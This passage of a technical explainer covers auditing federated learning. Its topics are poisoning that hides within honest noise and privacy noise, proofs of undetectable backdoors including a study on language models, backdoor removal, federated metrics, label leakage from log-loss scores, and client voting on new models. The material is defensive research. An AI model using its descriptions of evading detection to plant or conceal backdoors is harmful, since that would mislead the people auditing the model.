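| Directions that honest deviations occupy | Honest variation along the attacker's direction | Attacker's shift divided by that variation |
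|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

Even slight agreement between clients makes the attacker's shift harder to detect from the length of the aggregate. If the average cosine between honest updates is 0.06, the updates are still almost perpendicular, but the length of their average rises from 0.1 to 0.26. The attacker's perpendicular shift would then lengthen the aggregate by less than 0.1%.

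### Shifts that accumulate

Small shifts become dangerous when they always point the same way. Suppose 1% of the clients are malicious, so that on average one takes part in each round. After T rounds their shifts add up to 0.01 · T, while independent honest deviations add up to only 0.1 · √T. Both reach a length of 1 after 100 rounds. After 400 rounds the malicious shift is 4 and the honest deviation 2, unless honest training has counteracted the shift. No single step looks unusual, and comparing the first model with the last can't confirm an attack, because the evaluator doesn't know where honest training would have led.

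Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects a wide class of training rules. The class includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, all of which ignore which client sent which update. For any such rule there is a training problem, even one with a simple bowl-shaped loss, on which the expected error never falls below a level proportional to

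δ · σ² / μ

Here δ is the share of malicious clients, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures the curvature of the loss. More training does not remove the error.

Their remedy is to average each client's updates over time, which reveals when a client keeps pushing the model in the same direction, as FedMAST's running score does. An evaluator who sees only the sums of clients' updates cannot do this, because a sum is the same whichever client sent which update.

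### Honest causes of unusual rounds

When the aggregate changes conspicuously, the evaluator has to explain why, and the cause may not be an attack. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* reports training a model on handwritten characters with federated averaging and no malicious clients, using learning rates chosen for ten clients per round. None of the five runs with ten clients failed, but four of the five with 800 collapsed, with training accuracy falling by at least half in a single round.

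Every collapse came with a jump in the length of the aggregate, which a model replacement attack might also cause. The paper attributes the collapses to clients whose data clashed with the current model, and a larger draw is more likely to include such clients. At 200 clients per round, one run succeeded and another collapsed, although they differed only in which clients the server happened to draw. Clipping the updates prevented the collapses.

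Rare data can look suspicious even when every client draws from the same distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, half of them from one class, a quarter from a second and so on. Models trained with the median or Krum learned only the two most common of the ten classes, even with no attacker present. Updates from the rare classes were too far from the majority to influence the result.

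More sensitive measurements would not resolve this ambiguity. Suppose only one client has users who write their sevens with a bar through the stem. An honest client would train the model to label these as sevens, while a malicious one would train it to label them as ones. Either update would change parameters that respond to the bar, and either would look unusual beside the other clients' updates. The evaluator might be able to infer from the parameters which label the model now gives to barred sevens, but deciding whether that label is correct requires knowledge of handwriting. If the data instead came from patients with a rare disease at one hospital, the only people able to judge the labels might be the staff who supplied the data.

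### Noise that weakens attacks and hides them

Differential privacy complicates detection, although it makes many attacks less effective. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) measured how much it weakens attacks, using handwritten digits and 2,400 clients. The server sampled 1% of the clients each round, and one attacker tried to plant a backdoor.

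| Protection | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Norm bound only | 37% |
| Norm bound with a little noise, too little for privacy | 16% |
| Noise added by each client, ε = 3 | 10% |
| Noise added by the server, ε = 3 | 6% |

Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. The last two rows have the same ε but give different guarantees, because noise added during a client's training protected single records and the server's noise protected whole clients. The norm bound alone accounts for much of the improvement. An attacker can also leave out the noise that clients are supposed to add. Naseri and colleagues found that when only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor could become more accurate than with no noise.

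In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six defences that inspect individual updates. When malicious clients also added the noise, backdoors succeeded less often, but the defences could barely distinguish malicious updates from honest ones.

The noise calculated earlier for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.037 in every parameter of the average and along any direction the evaluator might test. The attacker's shift of 0.01 is about a quarter of that. For an evaluator who has only the aggregate, the known-direction test therefore becomes almost useless for a single round, although its signal was 100 times the noise under ideal conditions.

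Testing many rounds together helps, because a steady shift grows faster than random noise. With one attacker in each round, the signal would take about 120 rounds to reach three times the noise. But every round weakens the privacy guarantee, which covers both malicious and honest clients.

### Undetectable backdoors

The limits so far depend on noise, missing records or missing knowledge. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that detection can be infeasible even for an evaluator who has the complete model. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They proved two main results:

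- **With access only to the model's outputs:** an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm finds even one input on which it differs from the original. This assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.
- **With access to all the parameters and the training data:** undetectable backdoors exist for certain networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. Depending on the network, the proof assumes the hardness of lattice problems, which underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, or of finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph.

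The second result is more relevant to an evaluator who inspects parameters, but it doesn't cover an ordinary deep network trained in a federation. It also assumes that the attacker runs the training and controls the random numbers, which a server might do but a client normally cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties, at least one of them honest, could generate the random numbers together.

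Later work has weakened one part of the result and extended others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based case, someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives the attacker no advantage.

One backdoor for deep networks gives its owner a real advantage: the ability to find very different inputs to which the model gives nearly the same output, such as a false match in a recognition system. It doesn't let the owner force a chosen label. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish them. This result requires the first layer to compress its input with fixed random weights, and the later layers must neither magnify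 nor shrink differences too much. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends computational undetectability to pretrained image classifiers with several layers, and concludes that defenders should concentrate on neutralising backdoors instead of detecting them.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more hopeful result for defenders facing attackers who only poison data. If the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor enters training only through the labels, the attacker's training procedure is a way of learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

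Kaneko tested this on four language models. For three published types of backdoor, the poisoned models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 80% to 88%. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume an attacker who controls the random numbers or the weights. It concerns reconstructing the rule from inputs that the defender already knows to be triggers or harmless. An auditor of the aggregate usually has no triggers, so the result does not provide a detection method for that auditor. The proof also does not cover a malicious client who edits its update directly.

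### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of each input, which removes the effect of small changes to the input. The defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger ones.

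In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead use structure in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model answers 100 for an input of 5. The defender picks a random number, such as 12, and asks for the answers to 17 (5 + 12) and 12. The model returns 51 and 36. The difference, 15, is the correct answer for 5, and the defender has found it without asking the model for its corrupted answer. Repeating this with other random numbers protects against the occasional wrong answer.

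The method needs only the model's outputs and assumes nothing about its training. But the correct answers must lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or medical scans have this structure, so using the method on the classifier in the running example remains a direction for research.

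### Wording an audit of the aggregate

An auditor who has only the aggregates can still report useful facts, provided each statement stays within what they support.

| Tempting statement | Statement that the aggregates can support |
|---|---|
| Client 37 caused the jump in round 10. | The last layer changed far more in round 10 than in the nine rounds before it. |
| No client sent a large update. | The average of the updates had a length of 0.3. |
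| An attacker was active in round 10. | Round 10 was unusual, and an attack, a fault or rare honest data could explain it. |
| Nobody poisoned the model. | Tests in the listed directions found no shift above the stated detection limit. |
| The model has no backdoor. | A search for the listed kinds of trigger found none. |

If the auditor sets the detection limit in the fourth row at three times the noise, the limit is 0.0003 when honest deviations spread over a million directions, 0.03 when they occupy a hundred, and 0.11 with the privacy noise for ε = 1. A single bounded attacker would shift the average by 0.01, which exceeds only the first of these limits.

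## Measuring performance on data that stays with the clients

In federated evaluation, the clients test the model themselves to measure how often it is right about their own cases. The evaluator needs this test because aggregates and parameters cannot show that accuracy.

### Clients that never train

Clients usually set aside some of their own examples for testing, as *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes* (2025) describes. The score measures how well the model handles new examples from clients that helped to train it. It may overestimate performance for clients that join later, because the model has already learned from the tested clients' particular traits, such as a phone owner's habits or a hospital's equipment.

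To measure performance on new clients, the evaluator has to keep whole clients out of training. *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the usual procedure for large networks of devices. A consortium of ten hospitals can hardly spare several members, but it can train ten models, leaving out a different hospital each time, and test each model on the hospital it left out. This estimates how well the training method works at a new hospital, but takes ten times as much computation.

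In the running example, the evaluator could reserve 100 of the 1,000 clients and proceed as follows:

1. Choose the test clients at random before training starts and exclude them from every training round.
2. Agree on the metrics, the score above which an answer counts as positive, and the rules for leaving out records.
3. Freeze the model and send it with its hash, so that every client can confirm that it is testing the same parameters.
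4. Have each client run the model on its examples and count the outcomes, such as correct and incorrect answers for each class.
5. Collect the counts, through secure aggregation if the server should see only totals.
6. Add up the counts, compute the metrics and report how many of the chosen clients replied.

Common federated-learning software automates much of this. OpenFL's *Federated Evaluation* describes a workflow that distributes a model, has each participant test it and aggregates the metrics. Flower's *Federated evaluation* describes how the operator sets the share of connected clients that test the model and the minimum number of clients to use. With 100 clients connected and a share of 0.1, ten clients test the model. An operator who wants to test only on clients that never trained the model has to keep the training and testing clients separate.

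Small details of the code can distort the result. In Flower's example, a client tests the model on only five or ten batches of 32 examples but reports the size of its whole test set. A client with 10,000 test examples would then get a weight of 10,000, even though its score could be based on as few as 160 of them.

### Weighting by client or by example

Suppose three clients return these results:

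| Client | Test examples | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| B | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| C | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The model answered 910 of the clients' 1,000 examples correctly, so its accuracy weighted by example is 91%. This is the chance that it is right about a randomly chosen example. The plain average of the three clients' accuracies is 68%, which is the expected accuracy for a randomly chosen client.

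Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, recommend weighting clients' results to match the training objective. For federated averaging, this means weighting each client by its number of examples. They add that weighting clients equally gives more information about fairness. An evaluator can report both averages, since a large gap between them shows that the model performs differently on small clients than on large ones.

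For many other metrics, none of these weights gives the right answer. Precision, for instance, is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. Suppose two clients have 500 test examples each. At one, 90 of 100 positive answers are correct, and at the other, 1 of 10. The average of the two precisions, 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.5, but in the combined data 91 of 110 positive answers are correct, a precision of 0.83.

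Stricker and colleagues compared the average of four participants' scores, weighted by number of examples, with the score computed on their combined data. The two always matched for accuracy. The average was off by up to 0.39 for class-weighted precision on small photographs, and by up to 0.26 for R² in solar power forecasts. The errors grew as the participants' results diverged.

The evaluator can ask clients for quantities that can be summed, such as true and false positives for each class, and compute the metric from the totals. R² requires an extra step because clients must measure deviations from the mean of the combined data, which they first have to calculate together. They can avoid this exchange by returning the count, sum and sum of squares of the true values, along with the sum of squared errors.

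### Why averaging local AUCs fails

Many medical models produce a risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer. The usual measure of their performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

Suppose the model gives hospital A's two positive cases scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and its two negative cases 0.7 and 0.6. It gives hospital B's positive cases 0.4 and 0.3 and its negative cases 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC at each hospital is 1. In the combined data, A's positive cases each score higher than all four negative cases, but B's each score higher than only two. Positive cases therefore score higher in 12 of 16 comparisons, so the combined AUC is 0.75.

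The pooled AUC can also overstate how well a model ranks patients within each hospital. Suppose a model gives every patient at one hospital a score of 0.8 and every patient at another 0.2. Nine of the ten patients at the first hospital are positive, compared with one of ten at the second. The model cannot rank patients within either hospital, so both local AUCs are 0.5, but the pooled AUC is 0.90. A doctor choosing between patients on one ward needs the local AUC.

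Clients can compute the pooled AUC without revealing individual scores by counting how many positive and negative cases fall into each score range. For hospitals A and B, the counts are:

| Score range | Positive cases, A | Positive cases, B | Negative cases, A | Negative cases, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0–0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

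Adding A's counts to B's preserves the order of all the cases and gives the correct AUC of 0.75. With only two ranges, split at 0.5, each range would contain two positive and two negative cases, so the estimated AUC would be 0.5.

*Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025) uses this method with secure aggregation and much finer ranges to reconstruct the whole ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between detecting positive cases and raising false alarms. With about 100 points per curve, the area between the estimated and true curves was often close to 0.001. It remained small with differential privacy at ε = 1, but the guarantee protects single records, which needs much less noise than protecting everything a client holds. Each histogram takes about 32 kilobytes at the paper's finer settings.

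Similar counts can show that a model's probabilities are wrong, which the AUC cannot. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of dying and 300 of them die, the predicted risk is too low even if the model ranks the patients perfectly. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) shows how to correct a poorly calibrated model under secure aggregation or differential privacy.

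### The site-by-site matrix

A single pooled score hides differences between sites. NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source toolkit for federated learning, can produce a matrix with one row per model and one column per client's dataset. According to the toolkit's *Cross Site Model Evaluation / Federated Evaluation*, each client tests the global model and the models trained by the other clients, and the server collects the results.

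Poor results from every model at one site suggest difficult cases, poor labels or a different way of recording data there. A local model that does well only at its own site has probably learned local peculiarities. For a hospital deciding whether to join the federation, the most relevant comparison is between the global model and the model it trained alone.

The matrix requires clients to share their local models, which can reveal training data. For federations that do not trust the server, NVFlare's *Client Controlled Workflows* offers a version in which clients send their models directly to each other, but the other clients still receive each model. FLIP, a platform built on FLARE, instead sends every client a set of models held by the server, which suits comparing successive global models.

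A 2026 Danish and Norwegian project shows how to read such a matrix. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used national registries to predict who would die within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. They converted both countries' records to a common format and trained a federated logistic regression. The table gives each model's AUC, with its interval in brackets.

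| Model | Danish test patients | Norwegian test patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 (0.789–0.822) | 0.791 (0.763–0.816) | 0.014 |
| Danish only | 0.806 (0.789–0.823) | 0.791 (0.764–0.815) | 0.015 |
| Norwegian only | 0.784 (0.766–0.801) | 0.802 (0.777–0.827) | 0.018 |

Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated learning made the model more generalisable, but the AUCs give little support for this. The federated model's AUC varied least between the countries, but the difference was only 0.001 smaller than the Danish model's, and the intervals are 0.03 to 0.05 wide. For Norwegian patients, the federated model did no better than the Danish model and slightly worse than the Norwegian one. The project also reports a relative precision-recall score. The gap between countries on this score was 0.14 for the federated model, 0.24 for the Danish and 0.40 for the Norwegian,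 but the intervals are wide and overlap.

All three models were tested on the same patients, so comparing their errors patient by patient would be more precise than comparing the intervals. A small difference between countries is also a doubtful measure of quality, because a model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 in both.

### How precise the score is

Suppose the accuracies measured by the 100 reserved clients have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of their average is then 15 / √100 = 1.5 percentage points. If their average is 85%, the 95% confidence interval for the average across all such clients is about 82% to 88%.

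Weighting by example can make the estimate much less precise. The effective number of clients is (Σ nₖ)² / Σ nₖ², where nₖ is the number of examples at client k. For three clients with 900, 50 and 50 examples, it is 1.2, so the 91% in the earlier example mostly measures performance on client A's data.

A comparison of two models is more precise if the same clients test both. If the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across 100 clients, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.5 points. If a separate group of 100 clients tested each model, the standard error would be 2.1 points.

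Differential privacy adds a second error. One client's accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so it can move the average of 100 clients by at most 0.01. To guarantee ε = 1, the server can add Laplace noise with scale 0.01 / ε = 0.01, which has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 1.4 percentage points. Together, the two errors come to about 2.1 percentage points, which is tolerable for a final test.

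Repeated tests make each result noisier because they share the privacy budget. If the evaluator tests the model every 10 rounds during 500 rounds of training, each of the 50 tests gets ε = 0.02, and the noise rises to 71 points. A model with 85% accuracy could easily appear to have 14% or 156%.

| Clients tested | Sampling error | Privacy noise, one evaluation | Privacy noise, 50 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
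| 100 | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 71 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0.14 points | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.15 points | 0.014 points | 0.7 points |

Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi (2025) note in *DP-Hype* that, with more careful accounting, the privacy loss can grow roughly with the square root of the number of evaluations. With Gaussian noise and δ = 0.00001, the formula used earlier for updates gives 26 points instead of 71 for 100 clients. This is still too large for following a model's progress, so a small federation should save its privacy budget for a few important decisions.

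### Choosing between models with noisy scores

Kuo and colleagues studied how these errors affect the choice of hyperparameters, settings the operator fixes before training, such as the learning rate. They trained models with 128 combinations of settings on each of four datasets and simulated searches that each picked the best of 16 combinations.

| Dataset | Task | Training clients | Evaluation clients |
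|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small photographs | 400 | 100 |
| FEMNIST | Classify handwritten characters | 3,500 | 360 |
| StackOverflow | Predict the next piece of text | 10,800 | 3,700 |
| Reddit | Predict the next piece of text | 40,000 | 10,000 |

Choosing a model by testing on a small sample of clients instead of all of them raised the chosen model's median error by up to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 points on the other datasets. The increase was larger when clients' data differed more. About 100 clients were enough to get close to the result of a full evaluation.

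Only three of the four datasets support that figure, because on CIFAR-10, 100 clients are the entire evaluation group. The figure also applies to choosing between settings, some of which were far better than others. Measuring one model's accuracy to within a percentage point takes many more clients. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.15 across clients, a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point requires about 860 of them.

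Unrepresentative clients did more harm than small samples. Powerful phones may take part more often, and the model may work better for their owners. Kuo and colleagues simulated this by favouring clients on which the model being tested was accurate. On CIFAR-10, with few clients sampled, the chosen model's error reached 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Some bad models made no errors on certain clients. For example, a model that always answers "cat" would score very well on a client that holds almost only pictures of cats.

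Missing replies can cause the same bias in a final test. If the model is 85% accurate for the 80 clients that reply and 60% accurate for the 20 that do not, the evaluator reports 85% when the average across all 100 clients is 80%. Asking more clients does not correct this if the same kind of client keeps failing to reply.

Privacy noise also made the search unreliable. With ε = 1 and fewer than 1% of clients sampled, the search did about as well as choosing settings at random, because the noise was so large. With 16 evaluations on 100 clients, for example, each evaluation has noise of √2 × 16 / 100, or about 23 percentage points. At ε = 0.1, three of the datasets needed about 30% of their evaluation clients to avoid this problem, and on CIFAR-10 the search often failed even with all of them. More sophisticated search methods, which make many quick comparisons, sometimes did worse than simple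 random search.

Kuo and colleagues suggest choosing the settings on public proxy data, then training once on the clients' data. This worked well between the two image datasets and between the two text datasets. Settings chosen on a badly matched proxy could be worse than random ones, although when the clients' scores were very noisy, even text data helped to choose settings for images. Proxy data can therefore help to find a good learning rate, but a score on proxy data is weak evidence of how accurate the finished model will be for the clients.

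Since then, Liebenow and colleagues have developed DP-Hype, which uses the clients' own data with less noise. Each client trains a model locally with every candidate setting and votes for the few that work best. Secure aggregation then produces noisy vote totals. If each client has one vote, changing that vote alters only two totals by one each, however many candidates there are. At ε = 1, the earlier formula gives noise of about five votes per candidate. With 100 clients and 50 candidates, a setting that leads by 30 votes would usually still win.

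The method assumes that clients have the resources for the training and that their data are similar enough for local results to predict the global one. It also does not measure the global model's performance, so the evaluator still needs a final test.

### What returned metrics reveal

A performance score can reveal the test labels used to compute it. The risk is greatest for log-loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct label. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) shows that one exact log-loss score can reveal every label in a test set of any size.

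Suppose a client has three test examples, and the server arranges for the model to give odds of 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 that the label is "yes". The probabilities of "yes" are then 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6. If the true labels are yes, no and yes, the model gives them probabilities of 2/3, 1/4 and 5/6, whose product is 10/72. The client reports an average log-loss of 0.658. The server multiplies this by −3 and takes the exponential, which gives 10/72. The denominator is 72 whatever the labels are, so the server can work out that the numerator is 10. Since 10 = 2 × 5, the first and third labels are "yes".

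Rounding the score or adding noise makes the labels harder to infer, but *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) presents attacks that work on noisy scores. In both papers, the attacker chooses the prediction for each example. A server in a federation sends a model instead, so to attack this way it would have to know the inputs or build a model that gives different inputs suitably different odds. Clients can make the attack harder by testing only the model produced by the verified training and by returning counts of correct answers.

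ROC curves also leak information about the data. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) summarises earlier work in which an attacker who had some of the data could use the curve to reconstruct the rest. In another attack, someone who knows every label but one tries each possible value for the missing label and checks which one reproduces the published curve.

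Noise meant to protect individual records does not hide facts about a whole client. *FHAUC* (Baykara, Ünal and Akgün, 2024) examines an earlier method, DPAUC, in which each client adds noise to its counts at many thresholds. At every threshold the true counts add up to the client's number of test examples, so the server can estimate that number by averaging out much of the noise. With ε = 1 and 100 thresholds, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 110, regardless of the true number. For a hospital with 100,000 test patients, that is about 0.1%. The server can estimate the numbers of positive and negative cases in the same way.

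### Computing the AUC under encryption

Baykara and colleagues propose a protocol that hides the counts altogether. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. At each threshold i, from the highest to the lowest, let TPᵢ and FPᵢ be the numbers of positive and negative cases that score above it. With P positive and N negative cases in total,

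AUC = Σᵢ (TPᵢ + TPᵢ₋₁) · (FPᵢ − FPᵢ₋₁) / (2 · P · N)

Hospitals A and B together have 2, 2, 4 and 4 true positives and 0, 2, 2 and 4 false positives at thresholds of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The sum is 0 + 8 + 0 + 16 = 24, and dividing it by 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 gives 0.75 again.

Each client encrypts its own sums and differences and sends them to the server. The server adds them across clients and computes the numerator and denominator in encrypted form. It cannot easily divide encrypted numbers, so the clients have to decrypt both and do the division. But P · N could reveal how many positive and negative cases the other clients have, especially if it has few factors. The server therefore chooses random numbers c and d and sends the clients

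- d · numerator + c · denominator, encrypted
- d · denominator, encrypted
- c / d

With c = 6 and d = 3, the clients decrypt 264 and 96. They divide 264 by 96 to get 2.75, then subtract c / d = 2 to get 0.75.

For 100 clients, the server needed 0.68 seconds on a single processor core, and the result was 99.93% accurate. The advantage over DPAUC, which adds noise, was greatest for small test sets. With 10,000 examples and a true AUC of 0.746, DPAUC at ε = 1 averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.24. With 1,000 examples, it gave values far above 1, the maximum possible AUC. With 458,407 examples, both methods were accurate.

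A second version of the protocol protects against a dishonest server by running the calculation twice with different random disguises and comparing the results. This nearly doubles the running time. Both versions assume that clients follow the protocol and that none passes the shared decryption key to the server. Encryption does not limit what the final AUC reveals, so comparing the exact AUCs from before and after a hospital leaves can expose facts about its patients, just as comparing two sums of updates can.

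### False reports

Clients may lie about their results, perhaps to get a weak model approved or a good one withdrawn. If the evaluator weights clients equally, one liar among 100 can shift the average accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. Weighting clients by the number of examples they report removes this limit, unless the evaluator caps the counts, as the server must in training. A client that claims as many examples as the other 99 combined, all answered correctly, raises the overall accuracy from 80% to 90%.

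An evaluator who can see each client's results can look for sudden changes. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) compares each client's reported loss with its own earlier trend and reduces the weight of clients that deviate. In its experiment, a client that began to manipulate its loss after an honest period stood out clearly. A client that lies consistently from the start might not stand out, and reserved clients that test a model only once have no earlier trend for comparison.

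Xu and Cormode suggest that clients using secure aggregation could prove in zero knowledge that their contributions stay within set limits. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), each client proves that its loss is below a threshold without revealing the loss. With a small model for classifying digits, a client needed less than half a second and sent a proof of under one kilobyte.

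Commey and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype checks only the comparison with the threshold, not the calculation of the loss, so a client can enter a falsely low number. Its pass-or-fail results also depend heavily on the threshold. For a model that recognises physical activities, about a third of clients passed with a loss threshold of 0.5 and nearly all passed with 1.0. Even a proof of the whole calculation would not show that a client had used genuine, representative examples. An inspector can check that on site in a consortium, but not across a fleet of phones.

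### Small groups

*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) warns that federated learning can create unexpected imbalances in accuracy. These barely change the overall score if the affected group is small. Suppose the 100 test clients hold 100 examples each, and 1% of all examples come from patients with a rare condition. If accuracy for those patients falls from 85% to 45%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points, which is well within the sampling error.

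Khan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for each class as well as each client. But with only 100 examples from the rare group, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 45% is about ±10 points, and it is wider if most of those patients come from two or three hospitals. The evaluator may have to reserve extra clients that treat the condition.

An evaluator can also report the average accuracy for the clients that fare worst. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) does this for the bottom 25%, with separate figures for classes that are rare or absent in a client's training data. Small test sets bias such figures downward. If a model is right 80% of the time for every client and each client tests it on 20 examples, the bottom quarter will average about 68% by chance alone. The evaluator can avoid this error by using half of each client's examples to identify the worst clients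 and the other half to measure their accuracy.

Performance on small groups is also hard to report privately. If one client may contribute up to 20 patients with the rare condition, a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1 for whole clients requires noise with a standard deviation of about 28 on a count of 100. If only one hospital treats the condition, the group's score would reveal that hospital's results.

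### Missing and unreliable labels

All these measurements require correct labels on the clients' data. For some tasks, the labels are generated automatically. A word predictor can be checked against the next word a person types, and a model that predicts death within a year of surgery can be checked against a death registry. Such labels can arrive late, so the mortality model can only be tested on patients who had surgery at least a year earlier.

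For photographs or scans, someone at the client has to label the test examples, but a few per client may be enough. If true accuracy varies between 100 clients with a standard deviation of 0.15, testing on 20 labelled examples each gives a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 points with unlimited examples. The examples need to be chosen at random, because choosing clear cases would inflate the score. The model's confidence scores can't replace labels, because a poorly calibrated model can be confident and wrong.

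Wrong labels also distort the result. If a model is right about 95% of yes-or-no cases and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 90.5%. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes FOCUS, a method that estimates the quality of each client's labels. It combines how well the global model performs on the client's data with how well the client's own model performs on a trusted benchmark. The method needs both individual models and benchmark data, which many evaluators lack. A consortium can instead have two experts label the same sample and measure how often they disagree.

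### Testing outside the federation

Testing on reserved clients shows how the model performs for similar clients, since the reserved ones share the federation's rules for joining, its data format and often its country. A hospital elsewhere may use different scanners or treat sicker patients, so a medical model also needs external validation, a test at a site that had no part in its development. Wiqvist and colleagues name the lack of external validation and of clinical use as key limitations of the colorectal cancer model.

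The procedure is the same as for reserved clients, except that the external site must first convert its records to the federation's format. Errors in the conversion can look like failures of the model, so the evaluator should compare basic figures, such as age and mortality, before testing. The evaluator should check calibration especially carefully, because a model can rank patients correctly at a new hospital and still overstate everyone's risk.

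One external site is a small sample. If accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single hospital can easily be 5 points from the average. Testing at four hospitals halves the standard error to 2.5 points. For a decision about one particular hospital, a test there is more useful than an average over others.

An external site may also be free to show the evaluator its test data under an ordinary research agreement. The evaluator can then check the labels, examine individual errors and rerun the model, without relying on what clients report.

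## Having clients vote on each new global model

Clients can test the global model during training as well as afterwards, and their results can stop a harmful round from taking effect. In BaFFLe, a method by Andreina and colleagues, randomly chosen clients check each new global model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. The voters judge only the global model, so nobody has to see an individual update and the federation can keep using secure aggregation. However, honest voters may lack the data that would expose an attack, and some voters may be working for the attacker.

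### How a vote works

BaFFLe looks for sudden changes in the kinds of mistakes the model makes. After the server has applied a round's aggregate, the vote proceeds as follows:

1. The server picks voters at random and sends them the new model and a history of recently accepted models.
2. Each voter runs all these models on its own labelled examples. For every class, it records how many examples of that class get a wrong label and how many other examples wrongly get that class's label.
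3. The voter calculates how much each error rate changed from one model to the next. With ten classes, each change consists of 20 numbers.
4. If the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model.
5. If the votes to reject reach a set number, called the quorum, the server discards the new model and starts the next round from the previous one. Otherwise, the new model joins the history.

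Error rates for each class can reveal a change that overall accuracy hides. Suppose a voter has 200 images. The new model mistakes five cars for birds that the old model labeled correctly as cars, but it corrects five of the old model's mistakes scattered over other classes. Overall accuracy stays the same, but the number of mislabeled cars and the number of images wrongly labeled as birds each rise by five, or 2.5% of the voter's images.

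The voter identifies outliers with the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own neighbours. Suppose an error rate changed by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points in earlier rounds and by 1.0 point in the latest. The new value is on average 0.75 points from its two nearest neighbours, 0.2 and 0.3, which are on average 0.125 points from their own two nearest neighbours. The new value is therefore six times as isolated as its neighbours. The full formula, which evens out very small distances, gives 5, and a normal value is about 1.

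The voter rejects the model if its factor exceeds the average for the last few accepted models. Ordinary values often exceed their recent average, so individual voters will raise false alarms, which the quorum has to filter out.

### Setting the quorum

A quorum that is too low lets malicious voters block good models, and one that is too high lets them protect poisoned ones. Let n be the number of voters, m the number of malicious voters and ρ the share of honest voters who judge correctly. If the model is clean, the malicious voters and the mistaken honest ones vote to reject it, which gives m + (1 − ρ)(n − m) votes. The quorum q must be higher than this. If the model is poisoned, only the honest voters who judge correctly vote to reject it, so q can be no higher than ρ(n − m). Together, these conditions give

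m + (1 − ρ)(n − m) < q ≤ ρ(n − m)

If two of ten voters are malicious and 90% of the honest voters judge correctly, the quorum q must be above 2.8 and no higher than 7.2, so any whole number from 3 to 7 works.

| Malicious voters among ten | Honest voters who judge correctly | Quorums that work |
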